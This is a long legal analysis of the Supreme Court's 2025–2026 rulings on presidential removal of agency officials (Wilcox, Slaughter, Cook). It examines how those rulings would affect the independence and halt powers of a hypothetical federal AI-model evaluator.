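The Supreme Court's order in *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025) is two pages long. The majority thought the government would probably show that both boards "exercise considerable executive power." It did not decide whether they fit an exception to the President's removal power, and it did not mention *Humphrey's Executor*. It also thought the government risked more harm if a dismissed official kept using executive power than a wrongly dismissed official risked if she could not do her job. The majority added that repeated removals and reinstatements would be disruptive, and that its reasoning did not threaten the Federal Reserve.

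Justice Kagan dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She thought the case was easy under existing law, because both boards were bipartisan bodies of the kind the Court had approved in 1935, and said the majority should change that law only after full briefing and argument. She saw no hurry, since fourteen Presidents had lived with these restrictions and the Court would surely take up the question within a year. The majority, she wrote, "all but declares *Humphrey's* itself the emergency." On the concern about disruption, she noted that Wilcox and Harris were back in their posts when the case arrived, so the Court's own order would remove them again.

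Kagan's most important objection was that the majority had weighed the President's interest against an official's wish to keep working, when it should have counted the public's loss. She argued that Congress had protected these officials so that a bipartisan group of specialists could reach decisions the White House did not fully control.

Kagan was right about that, and her point applies strongly to an AI evaluator. If a President fires its members for ordering a halt, the months of work they lose are the smallest part of the harm. The majority's comparison will also favor the government in almost every such case, because the more executive power an official has, the more the government can say it risks by leaving her in place. But the majority predicted the law correctly. If Wilcox had stayed, she would have spent a year using power that the courts later decided the President could take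 from her.

In *Trump v. Boyle* (July 2025), the Supreme Court majority extended its reasoning to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, calling the case "squarely controlled" by *Wilcox*. The majority wrote that interim orders do not settle the law, but that lower courts should take them into account when deciding whether to grant similar relief. Kagan objected that the majority was "layering nothing on nothing," because the only support for this barely explained order was an earlier one that the Court had also barely explained.

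Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the stay but wanted the Court to hear the underlying question without waiting for the appeals courts. He saw little use in further review by lower courts because they could not overrule a Supreme Court precedent, and waiting would leave the precedent's status uncertain.

Slaughter's case soon showed the confusion he had in mind. She had won in the district court on July 17, and on September 2 the D.C. Circuit ordered her reinstatement. The judges knew about the Supreme Court's signals, but Humphrey had also been an FTC commissioner, and they thought a precedent about the same agency left the government with no chance of success. She had been back at work for less than a week when Roberts suspended the reinstatement on September 8, as the National Law Review recounts.

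On September 22 the Supreme Court granted a full stay, without giving reasons, and agreed to hear the case in December. It asked the parties whether *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) should be overruled and whether a federal court can prevent a person's removal from office at all. If courts lack that power, a for-cause clause may entitle a dismissed commissioner to little more than back pay. Kagan, again in dissent, wrote that *Humphrey's Executor* governed until the Court overruled it.

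### The appeals court's ruling in December

The Supreme Court declined to hear Wilcox's and Harris's cases alongside *Slaughter*, so those cases stayed in the D.C. Circuit. A panel there heard argument on May 16 but did not decide until December 5, three days before the Supreme Court heard *Slaughter*.

The D.C. Circuit (2025) ruled two to one for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Justin Walker, still had to apply *Humphrey's Executor*, so he asked exactly which powers the Supreme Court had approved in 1935. He found that a commission with removal protection could have two narrow groups of powers. The first was to investigate, write reports and make recommendations to Congress. The second was to help a court work out a remedy, or decide cases as a judge would, without making policy.

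The labor board's powers went beyond those of the FTC of 1935 in four ways. It could make binding rules for whole industries. It made policy through its decisions in individual cases, and often reversed itself when its political makeup changed. It could order an employer to rehire workers and pay them lost wages, while the FTC could only order a company to stop doing something. It could also ask a district court for an injunction before its own proceedings ended, while the FTC could go to court on its own only to enforce a final order.

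Wilcox had pointed out that the board rarely used its power to make rules. Katsas replied that a court must look at the authority an agency has, even if the agency rarely uses it. By that reasoning, an AI evaluator could not have kept its removal protection by promising to issue halt orders only in emergencies.

Under the Katsas test, the example evaluator could have defended a simple halt order more easily than an order to retrain a model or compensate people it harmed. The commission may also need an emergency injunction against a dangerous model before it finishes its hearing, and Katsas counted the power to seek one against the labor board. He suggested that Humphrey's Executor might now cover only purely advisory agencies, such as the Commission on Civil Rights.

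Harris had a stronger case than Wilcox. Her board waits for employees to bring appeals, has no investigators and doesn't regulate private companies. Katsas conceded that it had much less rulemaking power than the labor board, but found that this power, together with the power to issue final decisions and award back pay, was enough to make its members removable at will. Judge Florence Pan dissented. She thought the board worked like a court, and that if its members could not be independent, no agency's members could. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit* (2025), she warned that the majority had given the President control of "approximately thirty-three previously independent agencies." The Congressional Research Service counted 16 boards with for-cause clauses, but it included only boards with full-time members.

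Wilcox and Harris had also proposed that, if the mix of executive power and removal protection was unconstitutional, the court could strike down the offending powers and leave the protection. Katsas refused, writing that courts had typically disregarded the removal restriction in such cases and that he would not go through each agency's powers and strike down some of them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Presidential Removal of MSPB and NLRB Members* reproduces the passage.

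In March 2026, Harris asked the Supreme Court to take her case. Her lawyers argued that *Slaughter* concerned an agency that makes policy, and that bodies that only judge cases have a separate history going back to the country's founding. The Court denied her petition on June 30, the day after it decided *Slaughter* (Mealey's, *U.S. High Court Denies Petition By MSPB Member Seeking Removal Review*, 2026). A denial is not a ruling on the merits, so the Court has not rejected her argument. But the D.C. Circuit's decision stands and binds the federal trial court in Washington, where many dismissed commissioners would sue.

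The government at first waived its right to respond to labor board member Gwynne Wilcox's petition, but the Supreme Court asked for a response in August, according to the docket for *Gwynne A. Wilcox, Petitioner v. Donald J. Trump* (2026). On October 19, the Court declined to hear her case, Kruzel (2026) reported in *US Supreme Court will not review Trump’s firing of labor board member*.

### Empty seats and one-party commissions

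The firings affected the agencies differently, depending largely on their quorum rules. The labor board needs three members to decide cases, and Wilcox's removal left it with two. Apart from her short returns, the board could not decide cases for about ten months. According to JD Supra's *Denied*, it regained a quorum in December 2025. The restored board had two Republican appointees and one Democratic appointee.

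The National Credit Union Administration, which regulates credit unions, faced a similar risk after Trump removed Todd Harper and Tanya Otsuka from its board. American Banker's *SCOTUS denies petition to immediately hear NCUA board case* raised the possibility that without them the agency could not deal with an 18% ceiling on credit union interest rates due to expire in March 2026.

The FTC, whose statute sets no quorum, kept working. It normally has three commissioners from the President's party and two from the other. By July 2025 it had three Republicans and no Democrats, so it had lost the members most likely to publicly object to a decision and explain why.

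Harris's firing may have influenced the members who came after her at the Merit Systems Protection Board. Her lawyers report that in September 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the board how to rule in pending cases brought by dismissed civil servants. They say the instruction carried an implied threat that members who refused would lose their jobs too. The threat is an inference by lawyers arguing for a client, but it is a reasonable one because the members knew what had happened to Harris.

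A President could use firings to block an AI evaluator's halt orders with or without a quorum rule. If the example evaluator needs three of its five members to issue a halt order, a President who wants to protect a company can fire three and leave the seats empty, without finding replacements or getting them through the Senate. If there is no quorum rule, he can fire the members who favor a halt and leave the others in place. A quorum rule would work better if developers needed the evaluator's approval before releasing a model. An evaluator without a quorum could not give that approval, so the company would press the President to fill the seats. However, safe models would also have to wait until the quorum was restored.

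### How long the courts took

Wilcox's case took almost 21 months from her dismissal to the Supreme Court's final refusal, and Harris's took more than 16. Slaughter waited about 15 months for a decision, although the justices had taken her case early. Bedoya's term was due to end in September 2026, so he would have had less than three months left to serve even if he had stayed in the suit and won.

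The district courts caused little of the delay. Howell ruled within weeks, and the judge in Harris's case ruled even faster. Appeals took most of the time. The Supreme Court could probably have answered the question several months earlier if it had agreed in May 2025 to take it up, as the government had asked in April.

Leading AI companies often release several models a year, so if the President fired an evaluator's head over a halt order, the lawsuit over the firing might last for the disputed model's whole commercial life. Meanwhile, the remaining members, or their replacements, could withdraw the order and let the company release the model. If the fired head won a year later, the court might award back pay and perhaps reinstatement, but by then the model could have been in public use for months, and the company might already have replaced it.

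## Trump v. Slaughter: the ruling of June 2026

The Supreme Court heard Rebecca Slaughter's case in December 2025 and ruled against her, 6–3, on June 29, 2026. Few lawyers were surprised. As the ABA Journal noted, the justices had been weakening *Humphrey's Executor* for years, and Chief Justice Roberts had called it a "dried husk" at oral argument.

Roberts's reasoning matters more than the result to anyone designing an AI evaluator, because lower courts will use it to decide which other officials Congress can still protect. Four other justices joined all of Roberts's opinion, and Justice Thomas joined all but one part.

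### Why one President must be able to dismiss officials

Roberts started from the opening words of Article II, which vest the executive power in a single President. In 1787, almost every state had a weak governor who could act only with a council's consent, and some delegates to the Constitutional Convention wanted something similar for the nation. Edmund Randolph called a single executive "the foetus of monarchy." The Convention chose one anyway, and Alexander Hamilton defended the choice in *The Federalist*, a series of essays urging the states to ratify the Constitution. He argued that when several people share executive power, each can blame the others, and the public can't tell whom to punish for a bad decision.

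The Framers assumed that Congress would create departments to help the President enforce the law, and that he would appoint people to run them. According to the Supreme Court majority, these officers use the President's power and have none of their own. If he could not dismiss them, they could use his power against his wishes, and the executive branch would in practice have several heads.

The Constitution does not say this explicitly, so Roberts looked for confirmation in the First Congress. The House of 1789 was divided over who could remove the heads of the new departments. Some members thought the Senate had to consent, and others thought Congress could choose any method. James Madison's group thought the Constitution already gave the President the power. Madison described a "chain of dependence" that ran from the lowest officers to the President, and from him to the community. Like Taft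 in *Myers*, Roberts read the final wording of the bill as a victory for Madison. He added that Presidents from Washington to Jackson had acted on the same understanding. Senator Daniel Webster, a fierce critic of Jackson's mass firings, conceded in 1835 that the power was "a settled point."

Roberts then cited two nineteenth-century decisions in which the Court had described the question as settled, and called *Myers* "perhaps our best word on the subject."

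### How the majority dealt with *Humphrey's Executor*

In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), Justice Sutherland wrote that the FTC exercised "no part of the executive power." Roberts took that statement literally and read the precedent to protect only agencies with no executive power. The remaining question was whether the FTC was one of them.

Later decisions had made it hard to believe that the FTC exercised no executive power. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court held that going to court to enforce a law is part of executing it, which is the President's responsibility. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), it wrote that an agency regulating private conduct under authority from Congress exercises executive power, even if the work looks like lawmaking. Chief Justice Rehnquist conceded in *Morrison* that the powers the FTC already had in 1935 would now count as executive, at least to some degree. By 2020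 the Court had twice refused to apply Sutherland's exception to a new kind of agency.

Roberts concluded that only one proposition from *Humphrey's* survived, that an agency with no executive power "need not fall within the rule of Presidential removal." He added that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist it with its own functions. He then wrote, "If anything more is left of *Humphrey's*, we overrule it."

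The Court could have ruled more narrowly. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) had pointed out that the D.C. Circuit's December ruling gave the justices a possible way to uphold Slaughter's removal without formally overruling Humphrey's Executor. They could have said that the modern FTC has more power than the FTC of 1935. Congress could then have argued that a less powerful commission still qualified for removal protection, and lower courts would have continued comparing each agency with the 1935 FTC.

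The Court usually follows its past decisions even when the current justices would have decided them differently, a practice called *stare decisis*. Before overruling a decision, it considers how well the decision was reasoned, how consistent it is with other cases, how workable its rule is, and how much people have relied on it. Roberts found that all four factors counted against *Humphrey's Executor*.

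He thought Sutherland's reasoning had simply relabeled executive work with the word "quasi." His reply comes closest in the opinion to defining executive power: "When an agency 'executes' a congressional mandate against private parties, it exercises executive power." The sentence has two conditions, that the agency is carrying out a statute and that it is doing so against someone outside the government. The Congressional Research Service quotes the same sentence and notes that the Court declined to give a comprehensive definition.

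Roberts needed little argument on consistency after the line of cases from *Buckley* to *Seila Law*. He noted that the Court had applied the exception only once, to the War Claims Commission in *Wiener*. On workability, he listed the competing accounts lower-court judges and lawyers had given of which agencies the exception covered.

Reliance was Slaughter's best factor, since Congress had repeatedly created agencies on the understanding that it could protect their members from removal. Roberts answered that this reliance was the problem. He compared Congress to someone claiming land by adverse possession, the rule that lets a squatter become the owner of a property after occupying it long enough. He wrote that no branch can acquire another's constitutional power that way.

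### The FTC's three executive powers

With the precedent gone, Roberts did not think the case was close. The FTC administers about 80 statutes, and he identified three powers it exercises under them that belong to the executive.

The Federal Trade Commission makes binding rules. Congress has told the commission to prevent "unfair or deceptive" practices, and the commissioners decide what those words cover. They also decide when websites must get a parent's consent before collecting a child's data, and what documents a company must supply before it buys another.

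The commission investigates a business, brings a complaint against it and decides the case in-house. A company may have to obey the resulting order before the case reaches a court, and can face financial penalties if it doesn't.

The FTC sues for the United States in federal court and chooses which remedies to seek. Roberts cited a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon in 2025 to show how much this power can cost a company. He wrote that the discretion to seek relief in court is "at the very core of executive authority."

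Roberts did not say whether one of these powers would have been enough by itself. It probably would have been, because he called each of them executive, and neither his sentence about private parties nor the rule in *Collins* sets a minimum amount of power. Congress therefore can't expect to save a commission's removal protection by giving the commission only two of the FTC's three powers.

### What the majority left undecided

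In Part III-B of the opinion, Roberts wrote that the FTC's work was so clearly executive that the Court did not need to define the limits of executive power. He then named some offices that might fall outside those limits.

For an AI evaluator, the most useful passage concerns offices without executive power. Roberts cited *Buckley*, in which the Court had contrasted the power to sue with powers of an "investigative and informative nature." He noted that such work may merely aid Congress in making laws. He gave the Boy Scouts of America, the Society of American Florists and Georgetown University, all federally chartered, as examples of bodies that Congress had created without giving them executive power. The examples show that such bodies can exist, but they are little help with a government laboratory that tests AI models, which is much closer to an ordinary agency than a university is.

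Roberts also left open the status of functions that the government had traditionally handled outside the executive branch. His example was the Federal Reserve, the subject of *Trump v. Cook*. He did not decide whether Congress may restrict the removal of judges on specialized courts such as the Tax Court, because nobody had briefed the question.

Thomas did not join Part III-B and did not explain why. He dissented in *Cook*, calling that decision "an unprecedented incursion on the Executive Branch," so he probably objected to the remarks about the Federal Reserve. Part III-B is still part of the Court's opinion because the other five justices in the majority joined it, but they only reserved questions there. A lawyer defending a protected evaluator can cite it to show that the law is unsettled, but will need other arguments to win.

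The justices also did not decide whether courts have any power to stop a President from removing an official, though they had asked the parties to brief that question. Since Trump had acted lawfully, Slaughter was not entitled to any remedy. In a footnote to her dissent, Justice Sotomayor concluded that courts can order reinstatement, citing a 1959 case in which the Supreme Court had approved it for an executive employee.

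### Sotomayor's dissent

Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, thought the 1935 decision alone should have settled the case. That decision concerned the same agency, the same clause and the same constitutional objection, and a unanimous Court had upheld the clause. Most of her 49-page opinion, however, deals with history.

She argued that in 1787 "executive power" had no fixed meaning that included removal at will. Parliament had often limited the King's power to dismiss even senior officials, and some state legislatures had limited their governors' power to do so, even though those states had clauses much like Article II's. The delegates never discussed removal at the Convention. In *The Federalist*, Hamilton wrote that the Senate's consent would be necessary "to displace as well as to appoint" officers. That is awkward for the majority, which relied on Hamilton for much of its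 argument about a single President. Roberts answered that scholars still debate whether "displace" meant remove or replace, and that by 1793 Hamilton was describing removal as part of the President's power.

The two sides also disagreed about what the First Congress had decided. Sotomayor pointed out that the House was debating whether the President needed the Senate's agreement to remove an officer, and that no version of the bill addressed limits on the reasons for removal. Roberts replied that the two questions were the same. He argued that if the Constitution itself gives the President the removal power, Congress cannot restrict it, just as it cannot restrict the pardon power.

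Sotomayor had the better account of what the House voted on. She could quote Saikrishna Prakash, a scholar generally sympathetic to presidential removal power, who wrote in 2006 that the House's decision did not endorse the view that Congress lacked authority to modify that power. In comparing removal with pardons, Roberts assumed that the removal power is equally absolute, which was the point in dispute. His best evidence was Madison's statement that the legislature had "no right to diminish or modify" the executive power. Sotomayor countered with another of Madison's remarks from 1789, that there might be strong reasons for the Comptroller of the Treasury, whose duties were partly judicial, not to serve at the President's pleasure. But as Roberts noted, Madison proposed that the Comptroller serve a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President."

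She also found early bodies that the President did not fully control. One was the Sinking Fund Commission, which Congress created in 1790 to help manage the national debt. Its members were three cabinet secretaries, the Vice President and the Chief Justice. Washington could fire the secretaries but not the other two. Roberts answered that Washington could at least have dropped those two from the commission. No President seems to have tried, so the example does not help either side much.

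Sotomayor's evidence from later practice is stronger. Congress protected the members of the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887, those of a powerful customs board in 1890, and later those of dozens of other agencies. Presidents of both parties signed the laws. Apart from Humphrey's own dismissal, the government could find almost no presidential objection to such clauses, and the one signing statement it cited came from a President who signed the bill anyway. Roberts replied that a long practice can still be unconstitutional. In *Chadha*, the Court had struck down the legislative veto, which let Congress cancel executive actions without passing a law, although Congress had written it into nearly 300 provisions over 50 years. Sotomayor distinguished that case by pointing to the Constitution's explicit instructions for passing a law, which have no equivalent for removing a commissioner.

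She described how Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor*. Within weeks of the decision, the House amended the bill for the National Labor Relations Board to add removal protection, and a committee report cited the decision as the reason. Congress renewed the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors the same year, after witnesses assured it that the ruling provided a sound legal basis. She called withdrawing permission for such protections after 90 years a "bait and switch" on an equal branch of government. She thought businesses and the public had also relied on the rule, because they expected some government decisions to depend on more than political favor.

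Roberts's answer to this was weak. If reliance does not count when the precedent was wrong, it will almost never count, because the Court rarely considers overruling a decision it thinks is right.

Sotomayor listed some of the agencies that the President would now probably control: the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the Chemical Safety Board, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Merit Systems Protection Board. Several do work that resembles AI regulation, since their members judge technical hazards and some can act against the companies responsible. She argued that appointments, budgets and removal for cause already gave Presidents plenty of influence over such bodies. Roberts thought this was not enough because the President would still have to work through people he did not trust, and he wrote that Congress may not "saddle him with those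 with whom he cannot work."

The dissent was least convincing on where Congress's power would stop. Slaughter's lawyers had proposed that courts ask whether a restriction was reasonable. Roberts objected that this test would let Congress remove the Environmental Protection Agency, the Commerce Department and most of the Justice Department from the President's control. Sotomayor replied that Congress had not done so in nearly a century, and that courts could still strike down a law that kept the President from performing his duties in areas like war and foreign affairs. Under her approach, the example evaluator's protection would probably have been valid. But a President could have argued that halting a model the armed forces were using interfered with those duties, and she gave no rule for deciding such a dispute.

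Her criticism of the limits the majority placed on its ruling was also fair. Roberts classed the FTC's in-house judging as executive but suggested that Tax Court judges might be different. The Court has long held that agencies exercise executive power when they decide cases, so it is hard to see what separates the two. She predicted years of litigation over this question and over officials below agency heads.

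### Gorsuch on the powers the President gained

Justice Gorsuch agreed with the majority about removal but worried about the consequences. He traced independent agencies to early twentieth-century scholars, including Woodrow Wilson and James Landis, who wanted experts to write rules, enforce them and judge disputes with little political interference. Congress never made these agencies fully independent of politics, but it did give them all three powers.

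Gorsuch argued that after 1935 Congress may have delegated more power because it believed a President could not easily use it. He made this claim cautiously, since Congress had also given broad powers to ordinary departments whose heads had no removal protection. Whatever Congress's reasons, the President now controls both the commissions and the departments. Gorsuch noted that the commissions can still judge disputes in-house, but now under presidential control.

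One of his examples shows how a President's allies might use such powers. In September 2025 the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, objected to a late-night host's remarks and suggested that his agency would have more work ahead if broadcasters did not act themselves. An official with halt power could make a much stronger threat, because an AI company can lose more from a few weeks without its main model than from a long investigation.

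Gorsuch doubted that Congress could repair the situation. Congress can delegate a power by simple majority, but a President who wants to keep the power will veto any bill that takes it back, and overriding a veto requires two-thirds of both houses. Gorsuch called this a ratchet. The problem is especially serious for halt power, because Congress would write the law before anyone knew how Presidents would use that power.

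With a sunset clause, the halt power would expire after, say, five years unless Congress renewed it, so a President who had abused it would need Congress's help to keep it. But the power could also lapse by accident, in a year when Congress was deadlocked and a dangerous model was about to be released.

Gorsuch wanted the Court to do more to enforce limits on what Congress may delegate. The nondelegation doctrine bars Congress from handing over its lawmaking power, and the major questions doctrine requires an agency claiming extraordinary power to point to clear authority in a statute. He would also send more disputes about private rights to judges and juries. No other justice joined his opinion, but parts of these doctrines already have majority support.

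They give Congress a reason to write AI laws in specific terms. A law that let commissioners halt any model they considered unreasonably dangerous would invite a challenge on these grounds, regardless of who could fire the commissioners. Naming the dangers, such as substantial help in making a biological weapon, and describing how to test for them would make the law easier to defend, but it would also go out of date faster.

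### The example evaluator's four powers

The members cannot keep for-cause protection if the commission has power (d), suing to enforce a halt order. Deciding whether to sue a developer, and what to ask the judge for, is the same discretion that Roberts placed at the core of executive authority. Before 2025, a commission that asked a court to order a halt looked safer than one that ordered the halt itself. It no longer does, because the Court considers suing even more plainly executive than issuing the order.

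Power (c) fails too. A halt order carries out a statute against a private company, so it meets both conditions in Roberts's sentence. It also closely resembles the FTC orders he described. Making the order temporary or reserving it for emergencies would not change its character.

Power (a) has the best chance, because testing and publishing look like the "investigative and informative" work in Part III-B. But elsewhere in the opinion, when criticizing Sutherland, Roberts described powers that were "investigative and prosecutorial alike" as quintessentially executive, and he discussed the FTC's investigations of businesses together with its enforcement orders.

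The passages are consistent if the purpose of an investigation determines what kind of power it is. Collecting facts to inform legislation helps Congress, while collecting them to find out whether a company has broken the law is a step in enforcing that law. An evaluator that studied what advanced models can do and reported to Congress would then have a reasonable argument for removal protection. The argument would be poor for an evaluator that checked whether each developer was complying with federal safety rules, even if it ran the same tests on the same models.

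Getting access to the models is also difficult. Developers guard their unreleased systems closely, and a serious test may require weeks of work inside the company. If the members could demand access and fine a company that refused, they would be executing a mandate against a private party before they had published anything. Voluntary testing avoids the legal problem, but the developer with the most to hide could decline.

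Sotomayor was not confident that investigative agencies would stay independent. She listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to come under presidential control. She did not analyze the board's powers, and the majority did not mention it, so its status remains open.

The argument for protecting members who exercise power (b), certifying that a model has crossed a danger threshold, depends on the certificate's legal effect. If the members publish the finding and it has no legal consequences, the certificate is just a more formal test result, and the argument for protection is about as strong as it is for power (a). Investors might still sell the developer's shares and customers might leave because of the finding, but those would be private decisions.

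If the statute forbids anyone to run a certified model, the members shut down a company's product when they interpret the threshold Congress set and apply it to that product. Roberts, quoting an earlier case, called carrying out such tasks "the very essence of 'execution' of the law." Congress could not avoid this by leaving the word "order" out of the statute. Requiring a hearing before the members vote would not help much either. In 1935 a hearing might have made the work quasi-judicial, but the Court has abandoned that category. Roberts did describe the War Claims Commission in *Wiener* as "a solely adjudicatory body" and did not say that he was overruling that case, but the claims commissioners had no authority over anyone's business.

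A third version would send the certificate to a cabinet secretary, who would decide whether to order a halt. The members would only advise, and a secretary whom the President could fire at will would make the decision that binds the company. This version probably gives certification its best chance of keeping any practical effect, but the Court has not approved it. *Buckley* concerned information that helps Congress, whereas this certificate would help the executive branch. The less freedom the secretary had to reject the certificate, the more the members would appear to be making the decision themselves.

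Giving the same people more than one of the four powers can also affect their protection from removal. Once a commissioner can order a halt or sue, the President can fire her for any reason, including a test result he dislikes. He can't remove her from her enforcement duties and leave her in charge of testing, so giving the example evaluator halt power would end whatever protection its members might have had as testers. If Congress wants protected testers, it has to put them in a separate body.

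### What survives when a court strikes out the protection

Slaughter had asked only for her job back, so the justices did not have to decide what should happen to the FTC's powers. In footnote 3, Roberts cited the Court's practice of striking only the invalid removal clause, and noted that Kagan and Sotomayor had agreed with that approach in *Seila Law*. He added that if the dissenters now believed Congress would rather have no agency than one under the President's control, they could say so in a case that raised the issue.

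Sotomayor quoted a 1941 study of the commissions that concluded that nobody in Congress had ever proposed the FTC without independence. She also suggested that if Congress had given the FTC too much power over the years, a court could strike out the excess and keep the removal protection. Roberts had done something similar in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), where he solved a problem with the appointment of patent judges by changing their powers. He did not respond to the comparison.

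Neither half of the FTC's statute was invalid alone. Congress may create a commission that regulates business, and it may be able to protect officials who have no executive power, but it can't combine the two. Dorf on Law's *Remedies Revisited in the Removal Case* (2025) argues that severability is a poor tool for such cases, because even a clause directing judges to save the rest of the statute does not specify which half to remove. The post also discusses a remedy that the law professor Michael Morley proposed in a brief. The Court would have restored Slaughter to office for a limited time and left the FTC's powers intact while Congress chose between reducing them and giving the President full control. If Congress did nothing, the agency would have become invalid. The justices did not take up the idea, which would have risked closing the FTC because of a deadlock in Congress.

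Companies have argued that if a statute's removal clause is unconstitutional, the whole statute is invalid. On Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, a writer described how this argument failed in a case against the National Labor Relations Board, partly because the board's statute has a severability clause. The Federal Power Act and the Natural Gas Act, which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission administers, have no such clause. The writer hoped the argument would fail there too but thought companies hostile to the commission would try it.

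They will probably lose, given footnote 3, and so will a developer that challenges an AI statute to escape a halt order. If Congress created the example evaluator without further instructions, a court would most likely strike the for-cause clause and leave all four powers in place. The commission could still shut down a model, but the President could fire members who refused to halt a rival's model or to let a friendly company restart its own.

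Before 2025, a clause ending the evaluator's halt power if a court struck down the removal protection would have guarded against a ruling that might never come. After *Slaughter*, that ruling is close to certain, so a Congress that included such a clause would in effect be creating an evaluator without halt power.

Congress could instead accept at-will removal and make the President's control harder to use. The Congressional Research Service lists several options, including quorum rules and supermajority votes, and notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned generally applicable rules on how agencies must act. It also warns that such rules can stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all. That would be a serious problem if four of five commissioners had to agree before halting a dangerous model.

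But Congress could require the four votes only for lifting a halt. If the statute also limited each party to three seats, a President who fired the members from the other party would be left with three votes, one too few to release the model. He would need the Senate to confirm another member from outside his party, and that member would then have to agree to the release. The halt would stay in force in the meantime, though he could make it much less effective by telling the remaining commissioners not to sue if the developer ignored it.

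## Trump v. Cook: the Federal Reserve exception

In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court let a Federal Reserve governor keep her job on the same day it ruled against Slaughter. Five justices upheld the kind of for-cause removal protection that six had denied to FTC commissioners. Only Chief Justice Roberts, who wrote both majority opinions, and Justice Kavanaugh were in the majority in both cases.

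### The attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook

The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors has seven members, who serve 14-year terms and help set interest rates. The President may remove them "for cause," but the statute does not list any causes. Lisa Cook's term runs until 2038.

On August 20, 2025, William Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, posted a letter online accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. According to Pulte, she took out two mortgages two weeks apart in 2021, before she joined the Board, and told each lender that the property would be her main residence. Lenders often charge less for a main residence. Trump demanded her resignation within half an hour, and on August 25 he announced that he had fired her. Cook denies the accusation. Prosecutors had filed no charges by mid-October 2026, according to *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (Rugaber,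 2026).

A district judge ordered the Board to let Cook keep working while she sued, and the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the order. The Supreme Court had allowed the government to keep other dismissed officials out of office during their lawsuits, but it left Cook in place, heard argument in January 2026 and ruled for her in June.

The government accepted, for this case, that Congress could protect the governors from removal without cause. It argued that courts could not review a President's finding of cause, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or competence counted as cause, and that even a wrongly dismissed governor could not return to work during a lawsuit. Roberts thought that accepting any of these arguments would, in practice, let the President remove governors at will.

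His answer on reinstatement relied on an old division between courts of law and courts of equity, which issued injunctions. Only a court of law could finally decide who held an office, but a court of equity could protect the person occupying it until then. Justice Thomas replied in dissent that the Supreme Court had never before upheld an injunction against a President's removal of an executive officer.

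*Slaughter* had left open whether courts can keep a dismissed official in office. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reads *Cook* as clarifying that they sometimes can, if the official is likely to win and meets the other requirements for an injunction. An AI evaluator would need valid removal protection to get such an injunction, but it would help her more than back pay because she could keep examining the model in dispute.

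### Cause, notice and a hearing

Cook argued that "cause" covered only the grounds that other statutes listed in 1935, such as neglect of duty and malfeasance, and so excluded private conduct before she took office. Roberts rejected her definition as too strict and the government's as too loose. He looked to the common law, under which a cause had to be substantial and bear on a person's fitness for the particular post.

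Congress had kept the Federal Reserve at a distance from ordinary politics, so Roberts required a "substantial threshold" for removing a governor. Courts should consider how serious the misconduct was, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether it shows unfitness or is an excuse to appoint someone more agreeable. Roberts did not decide whether mortgage fraud would be enough, or whether Cook had committed it.

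The high threshold depends on the Federal Reserve's history, so a protected AI tester could not assume that a court would apply the same threshold to her. Whether the alleged misconduct was connected to her duties would probably matter in her case too. An undisclosed stake in a company whose model she had tested would be a much stronger ground for removal than an error on a mortgage form.

The majority ruled for Cook on the narrower ground that she had received no proper notice or hearing. In 1901 and in *Shurtleff* in 1903, the Court had called both essential when a statute lists causes for removal or gives an officer a fixed term. Roberts presumed that Congress knew this rule when it created the Federal Reserve in 1913. A governor must get an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. The exchange can be entirely in writing, but a social media post telling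 her to resign does not meet these requirements.

Thomas called the old rule an aside, since neither of the officers in those cases had a fixed term and both lost. He also listed many statutes in which Congress explicitly required notice and a hearing. His criticism of the precedents is reasonable, but the government had conceded that the same sentence protects officers whose statutes list specific causes. The example evaluator's members have both a fixed term and listed causes. If Congress could constitutionally protect them, they would be entitled to a hearing even if the statute did not mention one.

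Justice Alito, joined by Justice Gorsuch, objected that the Court should have issued a short order in the fall of 2025 instead of delaying the case in the lower courts for nine months and then answering questions those courts had barely considered. He would have let Trump remove Cook for the time being, because he thought the district judge was wrong to exclude conduct before Cook took office as cause for removal and to treat her post as property under the Due Process Clause.

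Justice Barrett pointed out that the injunction barred Cook's removal on the grounds in Trump's letter, which seemed to rule out firing her for mortgage fraud even after a full hearing. Roberts answered that the injunction blocked only the August 2025 dismissal and that the President was free to try again.

Justice Jackson joined the majority but thought the balance of harms was enough to decide the case. In her view, a President suffers no injury from having to keep an official he wants to fire while a court decides whether he may. In *Wilcox*, the Court had counted that as a serious harm to the government.

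### The second attempt

Trump called the decision "strictly procedural," according to Semafor, and promised to act immediately. Central Banking's *Trump renews push to sack Fed governor Lisa Cook* reports that on August 5, 2026, a White House aide wrote to Cook that the President was considering removing her and gave her 21 days to respond. The letter, quoted in NPR's *Trump renews push to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook*, said that even if her conduct was not a felony, it appeared to show "gross negligence in financial transactions." Her lawyers answered that an inadvertent error is not fraud.

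In October Trump created a "committee of inquiry" to hold a hearing. Roberts had mentioned in his opinion that President Taft convened a committee with that name before deciding whether to dismiss two members of a customs board. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) identifies the three members as Trump's top economic adviser, his appointee to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and his choice for Labor Secretary. On November 6, both sides asked the district judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook after Supreme Court blocks* (2026). Cook's lawyers said on November 17 that she would not attend the hearing, calling the panel a façade for a decision already made. The committee had warned that it might hold her absence against her. The hearing was scheduled for December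 14, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Fed Governor Lisa Cook refuses White House hearing on Dec. 14* (2026).

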